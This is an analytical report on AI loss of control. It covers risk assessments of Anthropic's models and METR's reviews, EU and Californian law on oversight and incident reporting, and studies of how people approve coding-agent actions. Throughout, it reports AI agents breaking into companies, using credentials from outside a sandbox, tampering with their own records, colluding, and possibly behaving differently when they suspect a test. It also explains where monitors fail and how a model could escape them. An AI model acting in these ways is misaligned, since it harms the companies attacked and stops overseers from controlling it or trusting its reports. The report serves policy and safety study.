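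Nine days after the report's cut-off date, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies during tests. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's incident. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had already described the models' two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier system cards (the documents it publishes about each new model). The summer's incidents therefore mainly showed how much damage these known faults could do. The harm was still far from catastrophic, so the "low" grade for known misalignment holds, but only because a higher grade would require much greater harm.

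For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic offers four arguments:

- Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, did not turn out to have it, which makes it "unlikely" in these.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results suggested that it is "somewhat unlikely" to arise by accident.
- The particular training that these models received is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
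- The company's alignment tests make it "unlikely".

None of the four arguments supports more than "unlikely", yet the conclusion is "very unlikely". Several moderate arguments can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. These are not fully independent, because the first and last both assume that people looking for severe misalignment would have seen it. If the models can hide it, both arguments are weaker.

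Another problem with the alignment tests is that a developer may unintentionally train a model to pass them. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but Mowshowitz notes that Claude raises the same concern in its review of the argument, which the report includes. Because Claude is the model under assessment, its criticism is harder to dismiss than a favourable review, which would be worth little.

The case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker still, and Anthropic reports less confidence in it. Mowshowitz points out that a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Ordinary tests would then miss the problem, however many times Anthropic ran them.

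### What the safeguards would catch

Anthropic argues that if a model did try something harmful, it would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where monitors could detect them, at least one would be detected, and staff would then act.

The argument is stronger if the plan is long, as in a rogue deployment, because each action adds to the risk of detection. It is weaker if the monitors repeat the same error, and a monitor that accepts a model's explanation once will probably accept it again.

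Much of the monitoring of internal use also happens offline, after an agent has finished its work. Engineers can still remove a hidden flaw from code at that point, but it can be too late to contain a model that has copied itself to somebody else's computers. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible threats separately. For these, it relies on barriers such as the security around the model's weights, and argues that it would probably detect and contain an escape or a rogue deployment before it led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds this argument unconvincing for escapes, and doubts that the company could reliably stop a future model from getting out.

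Anthropic makes its weakest claim about safeguards for pervasive misalignment, where it thinks they are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. Mowshowitz rejects even that claim, arguing that if a model's behaviour were severely misaligned throughout and nobody had noticed, the monitors would already have failed, so it makes little sense to rely on them to prevent a catastrophe.

The company's recent record also gives reason for doubt. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice a dangerous model when it missed the break-ins during its own tests until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The August report disclosed another long oversight, a gap in the bioweapon filters that lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap concerned human misuse rather than misalignment, but in both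 cases the company relied on a safeguard without knowing that it wasn't working.

Anthropic deserves credit for making this public. The report somewhat reassured Mowshowitz, partly because the company volunteered so many of its own mistakes.

### METR agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the alignment training and safeguards that take up much of Anthropic's argument.

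They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism because a "low" rating is weak evidence if the methods often miss high risk, even though the rating may well be correct. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods would produce a "low" rating in 90% of cases where the risk is low and 70% of cases where it is high. A "low" rating should then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 16%.

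METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring, the safeguard that most needs to work, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", since they worked from that one document and did no new testing. A reviewer who works from the developer's account is well placed to find gaps in the reasoning but can't find an incident that the developer missed. Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication but did neither, and METR says that the company's feedback changed none of its conclusions.

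### Why limited capability is a temporary reason

Evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous is the most convenient kind of safety evidence, because it holds whatever the model's goals are. Evaluators don't have to work out those goals or trust a monitor to catch misbehavior. But the evidence applies only to that model. When a company trains a more capable one, the old finding doesn't show whether the new model would misuse its abilities, because nobody had to answer that question for the old model.

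The same monitors also protect less as models improve. Suppose each harmful action has a 12% chance of exposing a plan. A plan of 30 actions would go unnoticed about 2% of the time. A more capable model might need only three actions, and its plan would go unnoticed about 68% of the time with the same safeguards.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 could do so little. By June 2026, METR (2026) could not find the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, since it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose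 poor measures of success. METR based this conclusion partly on trends and on information from Anthropic, because the tasks alone could not establish an upper limit.

Model 2 already scored higher than Mythos 5 on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers (62.8% against 50.3%), according to Mowshowitz. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had much better access to the company's data than the October review, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

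At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured on software tasks, the length of task that leading models can complete would have grown about two and a half times between the report's cut-off date and early December. Stealth could improve more slowly or, as Anthropic warns in its list of limitations, change suddenly as models grow. Nobody can therefore say how long the July finding will hold, and the tests meant to detect a change might miss a model that had become good at concealment.

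Anthropic's thresholds are supposed to prompt stronger safeguards while the existing reasons for reassurance still hold. But the company sets the thresholds itself, and it had revised two of them since February. Waymo, by contrast, needs a regulator's permission to drive in a new area. Mowshowitz expects that a developer would find a way to change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

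### Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test of whether models keep to their limits. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

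Because the sandbox had gaps, these figures reflect the models' restraint, not the quality of the barrier. They appear to show a large improvement, with the newer model's rate less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's. The newer model refrained from doing something it could have done, and the argument from limited capability lacks evidence of this kind. A 3.1% rate would still be far too high for a company to leave such gaps open, since an agent that kept encountering them would probably use one eventually.

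Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspected a test in 90% of the sandbox scenarios and never overstepped in those. Its overstep rate in the remaining scenarios would then be 31%. In real use, with nothing to make it suspect a test, it would overstep almost as often as Mythos 5 did in the test. The published 3.1% rate is equally consistent with this model and with one whose suspicions don't affect its behavior.

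Suspicion could also distort the figure in the opposite direction. A model that thinks testers are judging its conduct has a reason to behave well, whereas one that thinks the systems around it are fake may be more willing to attack them, as Mythos 5 did in the summer. Voiced suspicion alone does not show which effect is stronger. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already raised the concern that awareness of being tested could weaken the company's alignment assessments. To solve this, testers need scenarios that a model cannot tell from ordinary work, or evidence from ordinary work itself, rather than more scenarios of the same kind.

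### How good the wider evidence is

The published research on loss of control has the same weakness. In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They assessed each study for three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a model that correctly answers questions about itself may understand its situation, or it may have memorised the answers. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property, and *external validity* is whether the result would hold in real use.

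Three of the researchers separately scored every study on each kind of validity, and the majority score was final. A single "insufficient" score made a study's evidence "speculative". Studies with mostly cautionary scores counted as weak evidence for or against a property, and only those with mostly good scores could count as strong.

| Property | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the broadest evidence, but under artificial conditions |
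| Reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, though the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The soundest study found against it, two others for it |

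Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, but they are grading the evidence rather than estimating a probability. Weak evidence doesn't imply a low probability: a side effect of a new drug can be common even if the only studies of it are poor. Anthropic's "low" is a judgement about the risk itself, so the two verdicts neither confirm nor contradict each other.

No study scored high on external validity, and perhaps none can for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody could responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it would copy itself and survive. The researchers therefore warn against taking a lack of evidence as a sign that models lack the capability. They also acknowledge that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

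The review is dated because it covers systems available up to mid-2025. Some of the real-world evidence that those studies lacked emerged in the summer of 2026, most clearly on reward hacking, when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company to try to beat a test. The verdict on situational awareness looks the most doubtful now that models' outputs so often mention that they may be in a test. Uuk and colleagues describe it as the verdict most sensitive to how they scored the studies. More generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

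The report assesses each property separately and does not model how they combine, although the combinations may matter most. A model that deceives people but can't recognise a test will probably try to deceive the testers too, and they can catch it, whereas a deceptive model that can recognise tests may pass them.

The review also excludes passive loss of control and systems that are unpredictable but do not seek power. It therefore does not cover a firm whose accountant has stopped reading the supplier agent's log, however good the evidence about the agent.

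## European and Californian law

Anthropic sets its own risk thresholds and grades its own evidence. The European Union and California have written parts of that process into law, so each has had to define human control of an AI system and the loss of that control. The EU has separate rules for each. California mainly regulates loss of control, which it measures largely by deaths, injuries and monetary damage.

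### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or running critical infrastructure. Others are safety parts of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the rule on human oversight, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

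- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter, as the taxis that stopped in front of San Francisco's fire engines showed.

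Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. It doesn't limit autonomy itself, so a system may take many steps on its own if somebody can follow and stop it. This is close to a legal definition of bounded autonomy, but the article doesn't specify how often anyone must check the system. For the supplier agent, the two days between readings of the log determined how much money the firm could lose.

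The item on automation bias comes closest to addressing passive loss of control, but an overseer can be aware of the bias and still approve everything. Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to assign competent and trained overseers, which partly addresses this problem.

The rule is strictest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

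### When the oversight rule will apply

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. The regulation explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

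Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. A hiring system sold in November 2027 could remain exempt from Article 14 as long as its maker does not significantly change the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Few of the agents in the earlier cases would be high-risk anyway, because the list of sensitive uses does not include tidying an inbox or taking a hacking test. The amending regulation does mention "Agentic AI" as an example in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Singapore's voluntary guidance is much more specific about agents.

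### Loss of control as a systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These rules have applied since August 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

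The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The Code's definition of loss of control doesn't mention recovery. Stix and colleagues observe that it doesn't necessarily imply the loss is irreversible, whereas the international safety report treats recovery as extremely costly or impossible. Yoshua Bengio led that report and also chaired one of the Code's working groups, so a lack of contact between the two groups can't fully explain the difference.

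The "or" in the Code's definition is ambiguous. It could mean that control is lost only when all three abilities are gone, just as someone who has lost the ability to read or write can usually do neither. On that reading, OpenAI kept control of its agents in July, because it could always shut them down. If losing any one ability is enough, OpenAI lost control, because it could not reliably direct them. The second reading seems to fit the Code's purpose better, since the Code covers early risks as well as final outcomes, but the wording supports both.

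A 2025 US federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control even more loosely. A system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" could count, so Summer Yue's email agent might have qualified.

### What a company must assess

A signatory must treat loss of control as a risk of its model from the start. The signatory must describe scenarios in which people might lose control, gather evidence, test the model, estimate the risk, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must complete the full process before the model goes on the market and run lighter tests at set points during development.

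The Code lists possible sources of risk to consider. Some are abilities of the model, including acting autonomously, evading oversight, copying itself and recognising when it is being tested. Others are tendencies, including resisting changes to its goals, "colluding" with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", meaning disregard for other people's protected interests or for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. OpenAI's agents showed both collusion and lawlessness a year after the Code appeared. The list also includes circumstances that people choose, such as a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight.

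Companies write their own acceptance criteria, and the main check on this is outside testing. In most cases a signatory must bring in qualified evaluators who don't depend on it financially. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A signatory that searches early and finds nobody suitable may go ahead without outside evaluators if it accounts for the added uncertainty.

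The Code also requires tests to have external validity, and no study in the review by Uuk and colleagues scored high on this. The Code allows a company to demonstrate external validity partly by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world. Such documentation is honest, but it does not remove the differences.

Its security rules treat a model as a possible insider threat. Companies must sandbox a model to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights out of their systems without authorisation. These sandboxes, like the one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), primarily protect the organisation that owns them.

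Article 14 specifies what the people supervising an AI system must be able to do to keep it within limits. The Code's provisions on loss of control cover the possibility that those abilities fail. Article 14 applies to a finished system with a particular use, while the Code applies to the underlying model, including during development. If an agent is built on a powerful model but has no high-risk use, only the Code applies.

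### The European duty to report

Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. Article 3(49), which Standard Intelligence summarises, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

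The Code adds deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm also triggers the duty.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
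| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company gets twice as long to report a death as a hack, presumably because a hack may still be spreading. The Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, which the law firm Freshfields gives as two, ten and fifteen days, include no five-day category.

The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also requires companies to record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because evidence of how an incident began is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone looks for it.

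### California's thresholds

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its central term is *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

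- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The second and third items both concern control. In the second, nobody is supervising the model, which resembles passive loss of control. In the third, the model evades the people who are supposed to control it. Neither is a catastrophic risk under the law unless the possible damage is large enough.

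Companies must report *critical safety incidents*, which come in four kinds:

1. Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

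The law uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Its reporting thresholds also produce odd results. A company must report a loss of control that results in someone's broken arm, but not one that destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, unless the model also deceived the company.

A company must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

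SB 53 also regulates the period before an incident. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These rules are less demanding than Waymo's permit because the company still writes its own limits, but it can be penalized for breaking them.

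### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

No regulator or court has published a ruling on whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The answers in the table are an interpretation of how the legal texts apply to the published facts. They assume that the laws cover both models involved, which is disputed in Europe.

| Clause | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
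| AI Act: death or serious harm to health | No | There were no reported injuries |
| AI Act: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, and it may not count as critical |
| AI Act: breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Possibly | Agents copied private data, which may have included personal data |
| AI Act: serious harm to property or the environment | Arguably | Agents broke into 41 production servers and stole source code |
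| Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | It was a cyberattack that reached production systems |
| SB 53: tampering with or theft of model weights | No | There were no reported injuries |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No | An unsupervised cyberattack fits, but the damage was apparently far below $1 billion |
| SB 53: loss of control | No | There were no reported injuries, whether or not OpenAI lost control |
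| SB 53: deceiving the developer | Arguably | Agents tampered with some of their own records |

The incident was probably reportable under European law, although the Code alone doesn't settle it. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so strictly a breach is a serious incident only if it causes one of the Act's four harms. The two most likely to apply are harm to property and a violation of data protection law. The drafters must have thought that a serious cyberattack would normally meet the definition, or the five-day deadline would have little purpose. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

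Whether the Act covers the models is harder to settle. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters off. The Code counts versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so the few dozen agents running on Sol provide the strongest basis for a duty to report. If all 700 had run on the research model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it owed no report, even with the same damage.

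OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. A more aggressive reading would count the five days from 27 June, when staff traced an alert to agents that had taken over an internal service. If that takeover was already a serious breach, a first report was due on 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. This reading is a stretch, because the takeover had not clearly caused any of the four harms. But that was the last point at which a report could have prompted someone outside OpenAI to ask why the test was still running.

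Only the clause on deception in SB 53 could plausibly have required OpenAI to report the episode. The clause's exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because this test was designed to elicit hacking, not attempts to deceive OpenAI. It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques", since breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive and the known cases of tampering with records were small and obvious. OpenAI could also deny that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though that would be hard to reconcile with calling it a "warning shot". If the clause applied, the report was due on 4 August.

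No Californian filing has become public, but this is little evidence that none has been made, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

### What European officials have said

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He was answering questions about thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly taking over a German website in May, so his remark doesn't establish that OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face incident. Regnier also said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", so the Commission evidently doesn't reserve "loss of control" for irreversible cases.

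The same day, Hennis (2026) argued in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that an incident at a wiki, apparently the same website, fell below the Act's threshold. A follow-up, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, appeared a day later. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission knew of a separate security incident, called "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A company may be acting in good faith both when it reports one doubtful case and when it doesn't report another.

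In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, the companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office gained its enforcement powers only in August, after the attack, but the duty to report took effect a year earlier.

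Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases. The requests do not settle this, because a regulator can ask questions before deciding whether a company broke the rules.

### What a harm threshold misses

The Code defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. In one example, an agent at AISI offered malicious code to a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. Thresholds based on harm exclude such events.

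A regulator that hears only about serious harm can miss a lot of information. Suppose one overstep in 200 causes serious harm, independently of the others. A company with 100 oversteps would then have about a 61% chance that none of them caused serious harm (0.995 to the power of 100 is 0.606). In that case, the regulator would receive no reports and might conclude that all was well, even though the company's logs contained a clear pattern of oversteps.

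Both texts partly cover near misses. SB 53's clause on deception requires no actual harm, but it covers only deception of the developer. It would not cover an agent that invents several people to deceive a stranger, as AISI's did. Under the Code, companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and near misses can trigger a review of their safety framework. The AI Office hears about near misses mainly as background to a serious incident that has already happened.

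There are still good reasons to have a threshold. If a company's agents completed 10 million tasks a day and overstepped in one of every 10,000, a duty to report every overstep would produce 1,000 reports a day, most of them about minor errors such as misfiled emails. Staff at the AI Office would have to search these reports for the next incident like the one at Hugging Face. With a clear threshold, a company also knows when it is breaking the law, which matters if the fine is large. Stix and colleagues warn that calling minor events a loss of control risks "crying wolf" and could make people dismiss the larger threat.

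A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The deadlines in both texts start when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has fewer reports to write. Anthropic found its break-ins only by reviewing old test records, and companies would have less reason to do such reviews if each one created a lot of extra work.

These arguments justify a threshold for urgent reports, but not keeping near misses inside the company. Regulators could require a prompt report for serious harm and a regular summary of all other incidents, including near misses, grouped by type. California already receives quarterly summaries of risk assessments, which could also cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries for setting up such systems. Aviation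 is the familiar precedent, since American pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since the 1970s.

Uuk and colleagues call monitoring and incident reporting necessary but insufficient. They point out that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace it to a model or recover from it. Better reporting thresholds would not solve this problem, and a report filed within 15 days may still come too late for anyone to act on it.

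### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

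The subjects are sensible, and the first three correspond to duties that already exist in some form in the EU. But the proposal does not define "control," which could mean a working off-switch, the approval of important decisions, or the ability to direct, modify and shut down a model, as in the Code. It also does not specify which humans must have control. An agent hijacked by a thief could still be under human control, and a developer, a user and a government can disagree about what a system should do.

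The word "always" is also ambiguous. If it covers brief and local failures, companies broke the principle several times in the summer of 2026. If it covers only permanent ones, a fleet of agents could ignore its instructions for eight weeks without breaking the principle, provided somebody eventually switched the agents off. The proposal doesn't specify how serious an incident must be before a state or company has to disclose it, who would carry out the independent checks, or what would happen to a signatory that failed one.

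## Routine approval and military targeting

A person who approves every request still formally complies with any rule that humans must keep control of AI. This passive loss of control can occur even when the agent stays within all its limits. Logs rarely reveal it, because they record that a person approved a request but not whether the person read it. Coding agents provide some of the best measurements of how people approve requests in practice, since programmers may answer dozens of requests a day.

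### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they told it to stop asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined what users chose in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Measure | Newer users, or earlier date | More experienced users, or later date |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
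| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |
| Length of the longest turns (top 0.1%) | under 25 minutes (late September) | over 45 minutes (early January) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

A turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, so the growth in the third row is limited to the longest turns, about one in a thousand. That growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust explains part of it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

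The first two rows cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The experienced group therefore consists of unusually heavy users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages are probably lower.

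Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be sensible if 97% of the requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. These figures don't show how carefully people read what they approve, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

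The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, most would still get through.

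Adding a second approver gives limited protection. If two people each catch 13.6% and their misses are independent, together they catch about 25%. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a face match relies on each of them doing much better than these testers.

### Does supervising wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to guard against its mistakes while also trying to finish a task. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, so the user falls back on quick judgements. Over time, the user also stops practising the work and loses the skill needed to recognise a mistake.

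The argument about skill goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine becomes more capable.

Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence:

- Programmers report that approving an agent's steps is tedious and that they feel distant from the code they have to review.
- Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
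- Users of chatbots took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.
- In an early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions.

This evidence supports inattention much better than lasting loss of skill. Low brain connectivity while a machine helps write an essay may only mean the person is doing less of the work at that moment. Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents as "emerging", and much of the other evidence comes from other kinds of automation. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits their account of fatigue, but it happened within a single session, and a break might reverse it.

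They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. This hypothesis does not depend on bad intent from the developer or the model.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose work even after an overseer has stopped paying attention. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output and give anyone who misses them a rest or retraining. Anthropic's dangerous command was in effect a planted error, and 86% of the testers missed it. Employers can also rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers this way is a form of workplace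 surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

A sceptic might expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. The difference is real, but people may still be able to learn to make those decisions well.

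### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's February study found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so they may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic concludes that good oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and advises regulators against making people approve every action.

The Decoder objects that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. But the increase, from 5% to 9% of turns, is larger over a whole session. If each turn carries an independent risk of interruption, the chance of at least one interruption in ten turns rises from 40% to 61%.

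In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users were paying attention, but someone who interrupts because the agent is slow may still miss a dangerous command.

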